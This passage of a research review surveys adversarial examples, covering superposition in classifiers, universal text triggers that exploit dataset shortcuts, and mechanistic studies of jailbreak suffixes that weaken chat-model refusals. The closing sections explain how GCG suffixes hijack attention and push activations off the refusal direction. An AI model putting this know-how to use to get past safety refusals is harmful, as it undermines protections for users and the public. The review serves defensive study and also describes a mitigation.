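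The agreement is expected for a method that follows gradients, because in a linear network the gradient of z_k − z_j is exactly the vector in Proposition 1. A method that tries random changes without using gradients is more informative, and it still reached 0.55 with 90 classes. Shi and colleagues also point out that the formula does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because it holds for any linear network of this form, with or without superposition.

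A better test is to remove the superposition. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the researchers kept two dimensions and increased the number of classes from two to eight, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1%. Crowding may not explain the whole drop, because adding classes also makes the task harder: the second-highest class score tends to be closer to the highest. In another test, the researchers forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

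Stevinson and colleagues studied how attacks transfer between models by varying which classes tended to be active together in the training data. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs. With independent classes, the networks arranged their class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When each class tended to appear with a partner, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbours often appeared together, almost every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

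A second proposition explains this. Suppose one network's directions are a rotated or mirrored copy of another's, so that a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I turns W_e into QW_e and each w_c into Qw_c. The best perturbation becomes (QW_e)ᵀQ(w_k − w_j), which simplifies to the original W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). The two networks can therefore have different activations but identical best attacks, because an attack depends only on how much the directions overlap. Networks trained on the same data may pack their features together in the same way, which is a possible mechanism for the shared-feature claim.

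### Image classifiers

The researchers then inserted a similar bottleneck just before the final scores of vision transformers to test whether the overlaps between class directions predict an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the "ship" score and lowered the "horse" score. For each successful attack, they calculated how strongly the perturbation pushed each class and correlated this with the overlaps, excluding the original and target classes.

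On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Part of this pattern is probably unavoidable, because when ten class scores depend on only two activations, any change that swaps two classes must move the other eight scores in a largely predictable way. The transformers with two-dimensional bottlenecks also classified only 59% of clean pictures correctly. But lost accuracy does not explain the trend, because ResNet-50 networks with the same bottlenecks stayed above 94% accuracy, and their correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

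Widening the bottleneck did little to improve robustness. The transformers' accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, although interference between the classes fell to about a fifth of its original level. Accuracy on clean images also rose, and the ten-dimensional network lost a slightly larger share of its correct classifications to the attack. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability is not simply due to a lack of capacity. They also show that a network remains about as easy to fool after most of the interference in its last layer is removed. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

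The networks in the 2016 study of universal perturbations computed their 1,000 class scores from between 1,024 and 4,096 activations, so their class directions could all be perpendicular. If superposition explains those perturbations, the interference must be among other features, probably in earlier layers, whose directions nobody knows in advance.

The transformers arranged the classes similarly from different random starting points, for example with "cat" close to "dog". This similarity disappeared when the researchers started from a transformer already trained on millions of other pictures. That network made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10, and its class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. Networks may therefore arrange classes similarly because they confuse the same ones, in which case this explanation of transfer would apply less to very accurate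 models.

### Robust training and the number of features

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist perturbations should reduce it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability on toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 activations and reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks stored more of them, and vulnerability rose almost in step with the number of features per dimension. The one marked dip came when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, as in the example with a single activation. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, which probably leaves an attacker few small effects to add together.

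Training on perturbed inputs reduced the number of features per dimension. Networks trained this way were often harder to fool than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number.

Because nobody can count the features of a real image classifier directly, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions chosen from a long list. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust ResNet18 networks more accurately than those of standard ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that the robust networks have less superposition, and say they know of no other explanation. But the robust networks' activations would also be easier to rebuild if they varied along fewer dimensions, even with just as many features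 per dimension.

They also counted active directions in attacked pictures. In the last stage of ResNet18, an attack with many steps raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks exploit many features at once. A single-step attack raised it only to 128, so adversarial pictures do not always have many more active directions.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that robust training makes a network discard its non-robust features, leaving fewer to pack. In toy data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the robustly trained networks dropped exactly the weak ones. The settings made this outcome likely, because the permitted perturbation was, by a rough calculation, at least five times the size of an active weak feature, so a network could hardly have relied on those features under attack.

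Results from trained classifiers are more mixed. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders but counted features by how evenly activity was spread among them, so ten equally active features count as ten, but the count is little more than one if a single feature dominates. In simple networks trained to distinguish two classes of small greyscale images, robust training increased this count, at most doubling it. With ten classes, the count usually fell, by as much as 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features, including ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This measure and Gorton and Lewis's are both indirect, so they may not measure the same thing. Still, a network can apparently become more robust while using more features, which a simple link between superposition and vulnerability does not predict.

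### Overlaps that recur in language models

Language models offer some evidence that different networks crowd the same features together. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, using sparse autoencoders whose features each had a short machine-written description. They looked for pairs of features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions, such as places and programming-language data types. When they pushed a model's activations along one feature in a pair, words related to the other feature became more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap.

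Many of these pairs occurred in both models. The researchers examined 459,229 shared pairs whose features had an overlap above 0.4 but little similarity in their descriptions. They used two larger language models to check whether the features in each pair might be related in some less obvious way. At least one of the larger models identified a plausible link in only 27.7% of the pairs.

A shortage of dimensions does not explain overlaps this large. Layers in the two small models have 512 and 768 dimensions, where random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, and even tens of thousands of features could be arranged with a typical overlap no greater than that. An overlap of 0.4 suggests that the two features overlap for another reason, probably patterns in the text that both models learned from. In a further test, one of the judging models compared two pairs of features whose descriptions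 were equally dissimilar but whose overlaps differed. It judged the pair with the larger overlap to be more related 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the "unrelated" features may therefore be related in ways the short descriptions miss.

The interference carried over only weakly to larger models. Gong and colleagues checked whether text associated with overlapping features made words about places, numbers or science more likely in two Llama models and one Gemma model. Such words were among the 30 most likely continuations 0.3 to 6 percentage points more often than with random text. Several other topics showed no clear effect. These small differences are weaker evidence for the shared-feature claim than the recurrence of pairs in the two small models.

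### Few dimensions or few features

The bottleneck network with 90 classes and 30 dimensions has 4,005 pairs of classes, each with its own decision boundary. The normals of these boundaries all have the form W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), so they lie in a subspace of input space with at most 30 dimensions. If we calculated the singular values of the collected normals, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did for CaffeNet, every value after the thirtieth would be zero. The low-dimension claim is true of this network in the sense that its output depends on few directions. Yet all 90 classes matter to the output, and a typical attack alters the inputs of many of them. A perturbation can be universal because many features share a few dimensions, so its success is not evidence that only a few features matter.

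Universal perturbations can also arise because a few directions dominate. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to concentrate their weights in a small number of neurons while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. The more concentrated the weights were, the more vulnerable the networks became to both input-specific and universal perturbations. Making all the weights larger instead increased only the vulnerability to input-specific perturbations. This is more direct evidence about universality than the bottleneck experiments, in which Stevinson and colleagues computed a separate attack for each input. The results favour the view that universal perturbations depend on a few unusually sensitive directions, but they do not show how many features those directions carry.

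Stevinson and colleagues argue that knowing the sensitive subspace is not enough to predict an attack. They give an example of two networks that represent three classes in the same plane. In both networks, classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Class 3 points along (1, 1) in the first network and (1, −1) in the second, scaled to length 1. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the difference between the class directions, w_2 − w_1, is (−1, 1). Its inner product with class 3's direction is 0 in the first network and −√2 in the second, so the best attack leaves class 3 unchanged in the first network and strongly suppresses it in the second. An investigator who knew only the plane could not tell the two networks apart.

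Crowding also makes it harder to repair one behaviour without harming others, which is part of the tractability claim. In the network with four classes, the first activation determines both z1 and z3, the scores for classes 1 and 3. Removing it would stop a perturbation from acting through that direction, but both scores would be zero for every input, and the network could no longer recognise either class.

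## Short phrases that mislead text models on almost any input

Text models split their input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Replacing or adding a token is a visible change, so a universal perturbation for text cannot be imperceptibly small, as a slight change in pixel brightness can. Researchers usually look for a trigger instead, a short sequence of tokens that they add unchanged to every input. The trigger is not supposed to change the correct answer.

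### A small vector added to every token

Changing a text model's embeddings, the vectors it turns tokens into, is closer to the image case than changing the tokens themselves, because a vector can change by any amount. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, Gao and Oates (2019) added the same small vector to every token embedding in BERT, a widely used language model. With an L2 norm of 0.2, well below the average length of an embedding, the vector cut accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones from 92.9% to 58.5%. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 49.9%. A random vector of the same length changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on either task.

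BERT is therefore sensitive to particular directions in embedding space, regardless of the text. Both tasks have two labels that are about equally common, so accuracy would also be near 50% if the vector pushed almost every input towards the same label, as in the two-class linear model. Gao and Oates do not report accuracy separately for each label. Someone who can only type text cannot add such a vector, so the result concerns the model's geometry more than its security.

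### One word in front of a sentence

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, worked with real tokens. They looked for the trigger t_adv that minimises

E[L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t))],

where t is an input from the dataset, f(t_adv; t) is the model's output for the trigger followed by that input, and ỹ is the output the attacker wants. The loss L shrinks as the model becomes more confident in ỹ. Because E averages over the dataset, a trigger scores well only if it works on most inputs.

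One of their tasks was natural-language inference on the SNLI dataset. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues added one trigger word to the front of every hypothesis. They computed the triggers on two models, ESIM and DA, and tested whether the words transferred to a third, a version of DA with different embeddings. The table gives accuracy without a trigger and the average accuracy with the five most effective triggers for each label.

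| Correct label | ESIM | DA | Held-out model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.1% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

The most effective word, a negation, caused DA to label 99.4% of the entailment examples as contradictions. Some of these answers may not be errors, since a person who saw a stray negation in front of a sentence might also suspect a contradiction. For much the same reason, the researchers banned words that express an opinion in a separate test on film reviews.

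### Words that give away the label

Wallace and colleagues begin their explanation with how people wrote SNLI. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right, although the task should be close to guesswork without the caption, and always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. The workers had taken predictable shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. Cats were common in contradictions, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

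Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word goes with a label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. In an invented dataset of 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 per label, suppose "never" appears in 60, of which 50 are contradictions, 5 are entailments and 5 are neutral. For contradiction, the numerator is 50/3,000, or 1/60, and the denominator is 1/50 × 1/3, or 1/150. The ratio is 2.5, and its base-2 logarithm, the PMI, is about 1.3. For entailment, the ratio is 0.25 and the PMI is −2. A classifier that answered "contradiction" whenever "never" appeared would be right on 50 of those 60 hypotheses.

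A word that occurs only twice, both times in contradictions, would get an even higher ratio of 3. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count to keep such chance results from topping the list. In the invented example, this lowers the ratio to 1.25 for "never" and to about 1.01 for the rare word.

Wallace and colleagues ranked SNLI's words by their PMI with each label and checked where their triggers fell. All ten triggers aimed at contradiction were in the top 3% for that label, and eight of the ten aimed at neutral were in the top 2% for neutral. The match was weaker for entailment, where half were in the top 5% and one was at the 22nd percentile. Triggers aimed at entailment also hardly worked. The researchers suspect that models recognise entailment mainly by how many words the hypothesis shares with its premise, and no fixed word can increase that overlap for every pair. Gururangan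 and colleagues found such a pattern in the data, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Because the ranking is a correlation, Wallace and colleagues also ran a more convincing test in the other direction. They put three words with very high PMI for contradiction in front of entailed hypotheses, and DA's accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 3.8%. The word with the largest effect was an everyday noun with no negative meaning, so the model was not simply responding to negation as a person would.

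A trigger can nevertheless exaggerate how much a model normally depends on a particular word. Each of the five words most typical of contradiction occurs in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so although adding the word can change the model's answer, the model must classify nearly all contradictions without it. Shortcuts matter more as a group. ESIM got 92.6% right on the test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved, and 71.3% on the rest, which is still far better than guessing.

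### Where the shortcuts come from

If the writers' habits are the cause, different writers should leave different shortcuts. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian inference dataset, has one part written by lay people and another by experts. The three words most typical of contradiction were all negations in the lay part, but only one of the three was a negation in the expert part. Text written by language models has recurring patterns too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses, without the premises, did much better on data from other language models than on the human-written SNLI. Models trained on such data might therefore share shortcuts that no person introduced.

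*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes universal triggers for a model with a different task, checking claims against evidence, and 8 of the 18 best were again negations.

*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) showed that the shortcuts can be recovered from a trained model without any of its data. Its triggers lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop that triggers computed with data produced. For SNLI, the method found the same negation word. The paper also used each model to generate text typical of a class according to that model, and reports that the words in this text have high PMI with that class. The averages are less striking than the examples. For SNLI, the words average around the 69th percentile, while randomly chosen words would average about the 50th.

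Word counts do not fully explain why these triggers work. The model in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) flags unfair terms in online contracts. Words chosen purely from dataset statistics reduced its accuracy from 80% to about 60%, and triggers computed from the model itself reduced it further.

### Planted answers in reading comprehension

Wallace and colleagues found a clearer exception in SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. They added a sequence containing a false answer, such as "new york" for every "where" question, and counted a success only if the model selected exactly that phrase. Against a model called BiDAF, the attack succeeded on 31.6% of "why" questions and between 44% and 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. The false answer alone succeeded on 0.6% of "why" questions and 14% to 29% of the others,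 so the surrounding words contributed a great deal. The surrounding words also worked with other answers, and replacing "new york" with "los angeles" gave a success rate of 49.2%.

Success rates ranged from 4% to 50% on three models that had not been used to compute the triggers. The triggers contributed little to some of this transfer. QANet, one of the three, chose the planted date for 20.8% of "when" questions when the full sequence was inserted and for 19.2% when only the date was.

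Pointwise mutual information (PMI) explains these triggers poorly. Wallace and colleagues used it to measure which words tend to appear within four tokens of a correct answer. "Because" had the highest PMI for "why" questions, but some trigger words never appeared near an answer of the relevant type. Sequences assembled from high-PMI words did only slightly better than the false answer alone. Word order also mattered. Shuffling the words of one "why" trigger cut its average success rate from 31.6% to 1.7%.

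In a different test, the researchers shortened every question to its question word. BiDAF then chose the planted answer 100% of the time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". The model was evidently using a cruder shortcut, matching the type of answer to the question word, such as a place for "where", and only the rest of the question made it less likely to choose the planted answer. This shortcut may also come from the training data, but word counts would not reveal it.

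### A region of meaning in GPT-2

GPT-2 continues text instead of classifying it, so it has no labels for a trigger word to be associated with. Wallace and colleagues computed a mostly nonsensical trigger using the 117-million-parameter version, and 63% of the resulting continuations were explicitly racist. The same trigger had a rate of 58% in the 345-million-parameter version, which they had not used to compute it. The trigger's one meaningful word, given alone, led to such text only 2% of the time.

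Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, propose that the trigger acts like a vector in the part of activation space where the model represents the text the trigger was optimised to produce. On this view, the model continues the nonsense as if it had read a meaningful racist sentence. To test this, they ran ten groups of sentences through the smaller GPT-2 and averaged the final layer's activations over each sentence's tokens, which gave 768 numbers per sentence. They then reduced these to fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.

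In three dimensions, the trigger and its variants clustered with the target text and with racist sentences not used in the optimisation. Positive sentences about the same ethnic groups were further away, so shared vocabulary does not fully explain the clustering. The trigger was still closest on average to the racist text with up to 250 dimensions and four distance measures.

Triggers for two other topics, opposition to vaccines and the belief that the Earth is flat, were close to their target texts but also to sentences arguing the opposite, and the model's continuations sometimes took the opposite side. These triggers seem to have captured the topic but not reliably the stance.

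Subhash and colleagues name the compression as their main limitation. They tried three methods and present the one that gave the most useful picture, and even the 250-dimensional distances were measured after UMAP. The choice of layer is also a problem, because the final layer's activations largely determine the next word. Any trigger that makes GPT-2 produce racist text should therefore resemble racist text there, whatever happened in earlier layers, so the closeness could be a result of the trigger's success rather than its cause. An intervention, such as adding the average difference between racist and neutral sentences at an earlier layer, would be more informative, but the study did not include one.

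### What optimised prompts consist of

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, compared how 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, plus a small one they trained on children's stories, internally process nonsensical prompts and ordinary text. They optimised each nonsensical prompt so that the model would continue it in nearly the same way as one particular ordinary prompt. The results show how a model can get from apparent gibberish to a specific output, although these prompts are not universal triggers.

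Melamed and colleagues removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's continuations changed. A single token usually had far more influence than the rest. It was most often punctuation, while nouns were the largest group among the other tokens. Ordinary prompts followed the same pattern, but the optimised prompts used rarer tokens, at least in the two models whose training text was available for counting. The researchers suggest that models have learned less about rare tokens, which may give these tokens unusually strong effects.

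A simple classifier could tell optimised prompts from ordinary ones using only a few of a layer's activations, but it did little better than chance at telling ordinary prompts from one another. The researchers then set the most distinctive activations to zero, expecting to disrupt the optimised prompts more. In most layers, this disrupted both kinds of prompt about equally, and more than zeroing random activations did. Ordinary prompts therefore also depend on the activations that identify optimised ones.

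Melamed and colleagues also compared the next-token predictions implied by each layer. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for the two prompts in a pair looked similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. This strengthens the doubt about the GPT-2 study, because similar activations at the final layer can follow quite different activations in the middle layers.

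### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

Newer models fail less dramatically. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, took irrelevant sentences found using a weaker model and added them to maths problems for DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the second figure counts a problem if any of three sentences led to an error. Even if the sentences had no effect, three independent attempts, each with a 1.5% chance of error, would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. The results for individual sentences are a better guide, and they range from no increase in errors to a doubling. Triggers that weaken the refusals of chat models are a separate case, because those models were trained specifically to avoid the output.

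### A direction, a regularity or both

For SNLI, the triggers reveal a regularity in the data that the models have learned. The trigger words recovered from a model match the dataset's statistics, and words picked using those statistics also mislead the models. This supports the claim that networks share features, but the shared feature here is in the training examples. Wallace and colleagues point out that they attacked only models trained on the same dataset, so transfer between those models does not show that networks in general converge on the same features.

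Separate evidence for a direction comes from Gao and Oates, who found one in BERT's embedding space that disrupts classification but did not check whether it resembles the embeddings of high-PMI words. A model might add up all its evidence for contradiction along one direction in activation space, so that dozens of trigger words act through that direction, or it might store each word's association separately. Comparing the activation changes that different triggers cause would help decide between these possibilities, but none of these studies did so. The region of meaning proposed for GPT-2 is a plausible hypothesis that has not been tested causally.

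The SNLI shortcuts are unusually easy to understand because anyone can find them by counting words, but they are harder to remove. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, making it a clue to those labels instead. They suggest balancing such words across the labels. Another approach gives less weight in training to examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that dropping this correction lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. That small difference is little evidence of whether the correction works, because SNLI's test examples contain the same shortcuts, so using them raises a model's score.

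## Suffixes that weaken refusal across many requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues reported that adding an optimised suffix, a short string of mostly meaningless text, to a request can make such models comply, and that some suffixes work on many different requests. Counting words explained most of the SNLI triggers, but it helps little with meaningless strings. Two studies from 2025 looked inside the models instead. One traced how information from the suffix reaches the answer, and the other measured how the suffix moves a model's activations relative to its refusal direction. Both used GCG, the method Zou and colleagues introduced.

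### How far one suffix reaches

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They collected 1,200 suffixes, both intermediate and final, from 300 runs of GCG that each targeted a single request. They then added each suffix to each of 741 harmful requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts, and graded the answers with a classifier. They define a suffix's universality as the share of requests on which it succeeds.

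Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A suffix made for one request can therefore transfer to hundreds of others on the same model, although the method used to make it did not reward this. Because success rates varied widely, the researchers could compare weak and strong suffixes made by the same method.

### The last tokens before the answer

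Chat software surrounds each message with template tokens that are the same whatever the user asks, and the last few come just before the model's answer. Information passes from one token to a later one only through attention, which gives each token a weighted sum of information from the tokens before it. Researchers can therefore cut the direct connection between two groups of tokens by setting the attention weights between them to zero.

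Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time. When they blocked the path to the final template tokens, almost every attack failed. Blocking other paths stopped the attacks only occasionally.

The suffix does more than make the answer open with words of agreement. To test whether that opening alone explains the attacks, the researchers supplied an agreeing opening themselves and blocked the same path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks that had succeeded still failed.

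They also tried to make failed attacks succeed. They took 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one with a suffix that failed and one with a suffix that succeeded, and copied the attention outputs at the final template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most pairs the model then complied. The first word of its answer had to match the successful run, because the template tokens are identical in both prompts and copying their attention outputs in every layer makes all their activations identical too. But later words could still draw on the failed prompt, so it is informative that the model usually kept complying.

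These tests suggest why one suffix can work on many requests. Whether the model refuses depends on the information that reaches the same few tokens in every request, so a suffix that controls this information can affect the response to all of them. This supports the part of the shared-feature claim that concerns inputs, although the tests show only a shared position in the prompt and do not yet show a shared direction.

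### Measuring dominance

To measure how much the suffix controls, Ben-Tov and colleagues look at the last template token. In each layer, attention adds a vector y to this token's activations, and y is the sum of contributions from all the tokens it attends to. If y_T is the part that comes from a group of tokens T, the group's dominance score is

D(T) = (y_T · y) / (y · y).

The scores of all the groups add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), so that y is (4, 0). The suffix's score is 12/16, or 0.75, and the request's is 0.25. The suffix's second entry doesn't count, because the request cancels it. A score can exceed 1 if another group's score is negative.

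Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, demands for a harmless opening, and hand-written jailbreaks on the same 30 requests. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes' dominance was more than 1.5 times that of any other kind, and in successful attacks the request contributed very little. They call this hijacking. Hand-written jailbreaks can also succeed, so getting past refusal evidently doesn't require such extreme dominance.

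For 350 suffixes, the researchers then averaged the dominance score over the 30 requests and compared this average with universality. In layer 20, the rank correlation was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. The first and last layers showed no correlation. The relationship also appeared when they used a single request or only attempts that the model had refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of success on the prompts where they measured it. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with 100 suffixes, the highest correlation was 0.62.

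A rank correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranking. The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because many of the suffixes came from different stages of the same run and probably resemble one another more than 350 independent suffixes would.

### Turning down the strongest links

If dominance helps the attacks, reducing it should weaken them. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the links from the user's message to the template tokens by attention score, and cut the contributions of the top 1% to a tenth. This requires no further training, and the defender doesn't need to know whether the message contains a suffix or where it starts.

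They tested the method on 1,500 prompts per model, chosen so that 60% of the attacks succeeded beforehand.

| Model | Success before | Success after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores fell by 0.9 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to harmless instructions with those of a reference model.

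This is some of the best evidence so far for the tractability claim, because analysing one attack method, mostly on one small model, led to a defence that worked on three models with little downside. However, the suffixes were made without the defence in place, so the test does not measure how well it would work against attackers who adapt to it.

### Along the refusal direction and across it

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025, since revised), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked for properties of requests and suffixes that predict transfer. They used Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they took 100 harmful requests and made 100 suffixes per request. They then paired each of the 10,000 suffixes with the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A larger language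 model labelled each answer as compliant or not, and a person who checked 2,000 of the labels agreed with 98.65% of them.

Some requests were vulnerable to many different suffixes. Certain suffixes also worked on many requests, and some worked on other requests despite failing on the one they were optimized for.

The predictors use the refusal direction r, a vector in activation space that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, obtained by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Let a be the activation vector at the end of a request, and a′ the vector when a suffix follows the request. Ball and colleagues define three quantities:

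- Refusal connectivity, a·r, is how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push, a·r − a′·r, is how far the suffix moves the activations against that direction.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of whatever remains of the change a′ − a after removing the part along r.

If r is (1, 0), a is (5, 1) and a′ is (2, 5), the connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the sideways shift is 4.

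### What predicts success on new requests

The researchers fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how each quantity changes the odds of success. They rescaled the quantities so that each coefficient refers to an increase of one standard deviation. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a coefficient of 3 multiplies them by about 20. In the table, the first number for each quantity comes from a regression on that quantity alone, and the second comes from a regression on all three. Numbers marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

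| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | 0.31 (n.s.), −1.29 | −1.54, −4.85 | 0.08 (n.s.), −1.38 | 0.07 (n.s.), −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Suffix push | 2.59, 3.05 | 2.87, 3.45 | 3.56, 3.61 | 1.28, 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.44, 0.29 | 0.08, −0.78 | 2.54, −0.28 | 1.06, 0.53 |

Suffix push is the most consistent predictor. Its coefficient is positive and significant for every model, and it is the largest coefficient in the joint regressions for every model except Vicuna, where connectivity has a larger one.

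Connectivity, or how strongly a request activates the refusal direction r, predicts little by itself in three of the models. In the joint regressions, though, higher connectivity predicts a lower chance that the suffix succeeds, significantly so in all but Llama 3.2. One possible explanation, which is not from the study, is that success depends only on the activation that remains along r after the suffix is added, which equals connectivity minus push. The two quantities would then be parts of a single measurement, and a joint regression would give connectivity a negative coefficient and push a positive one, as in the table.

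Orthogonal shift appears helpful in every model on its own, but its coefficient changes sign for Vicuna and Llama 2 once the regression includes push. Suffixes that move the activations a long way probably tend to move them both along r and orthogonally to it, so orthogonal shift may partly reflect the effect of push. Its small joint coefficients are only weak evidence that r is the only direction that matters, because orthogonal shift measures the total distance moved in all directions orthogonal to r, and one of those directions could be important even if the total distance is not.

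Similarity in meaning explained much less of the suffixes' success. Ball and colleagues compared the request each suffix was made for with the request they tested it on. Similarity explained at most 0.6% of the variation in success when they measured it with a separate model that represents sentence meaning, and at most 4.8% when they used the chat model's own activations. A suffix made for a request about weapons is therefore not much more likely to work on another request about weapons than on one about fraud. This makes it unlikely that the suffixes act mainly through the topic, which some of the GPT-2 triggers seemed to do.

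### From one model to another

Ball and colleagues tested how well suffixes transfer between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2.

For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the joint regression resembled the one within Qwen, with coefficients of −1.26 for connectivity, 1.34 for push and 0.53 for orthogonal shift. For transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, no coefficient was significant, probably because there were too few successes to analyse. The first result fits the claim that suffixes exploit similar weaknesses in different models, but one pair of models is not enough to establish it. Showing that the models' internal directions are alike would also require separate evidence.

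### Whether attention and direction are one mechanism

The two accounts could describe successive steps. Attention carries information about the request to the final template tokens, and the model activates its refusal direction there if the request is harmful. A suffix that draws attention away from the request would reduce activation along the refusal direction.

Arditi and colleagues observed both steps together in Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests with an adversarial suffix and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction stayed active with the random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix reduced its activation to about the level seen with harmless requests. The adversarial suffix also affected attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. The eight heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from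 the request to the suffix, and their contribution dropped. The experiment used only one adversarial suffix and one model.

The push depends on what the suffix contributes as well as on how much attention the request loses. Suppose a head gives the request a weight of 0.8, and the request contributes 10 along the refusal direction before weighting, so the head adds 8. A suffix then takes a weight of 0.5 and leaves the request with 0.4. If the suffix contributes nothing along that direction, the head adds 4, so the push is 8 − 4 = 4. If the suffix instead contributes −6 with the same weights, the head adds 4 − 3 = 1, so the push is 8 − 1 = 7.

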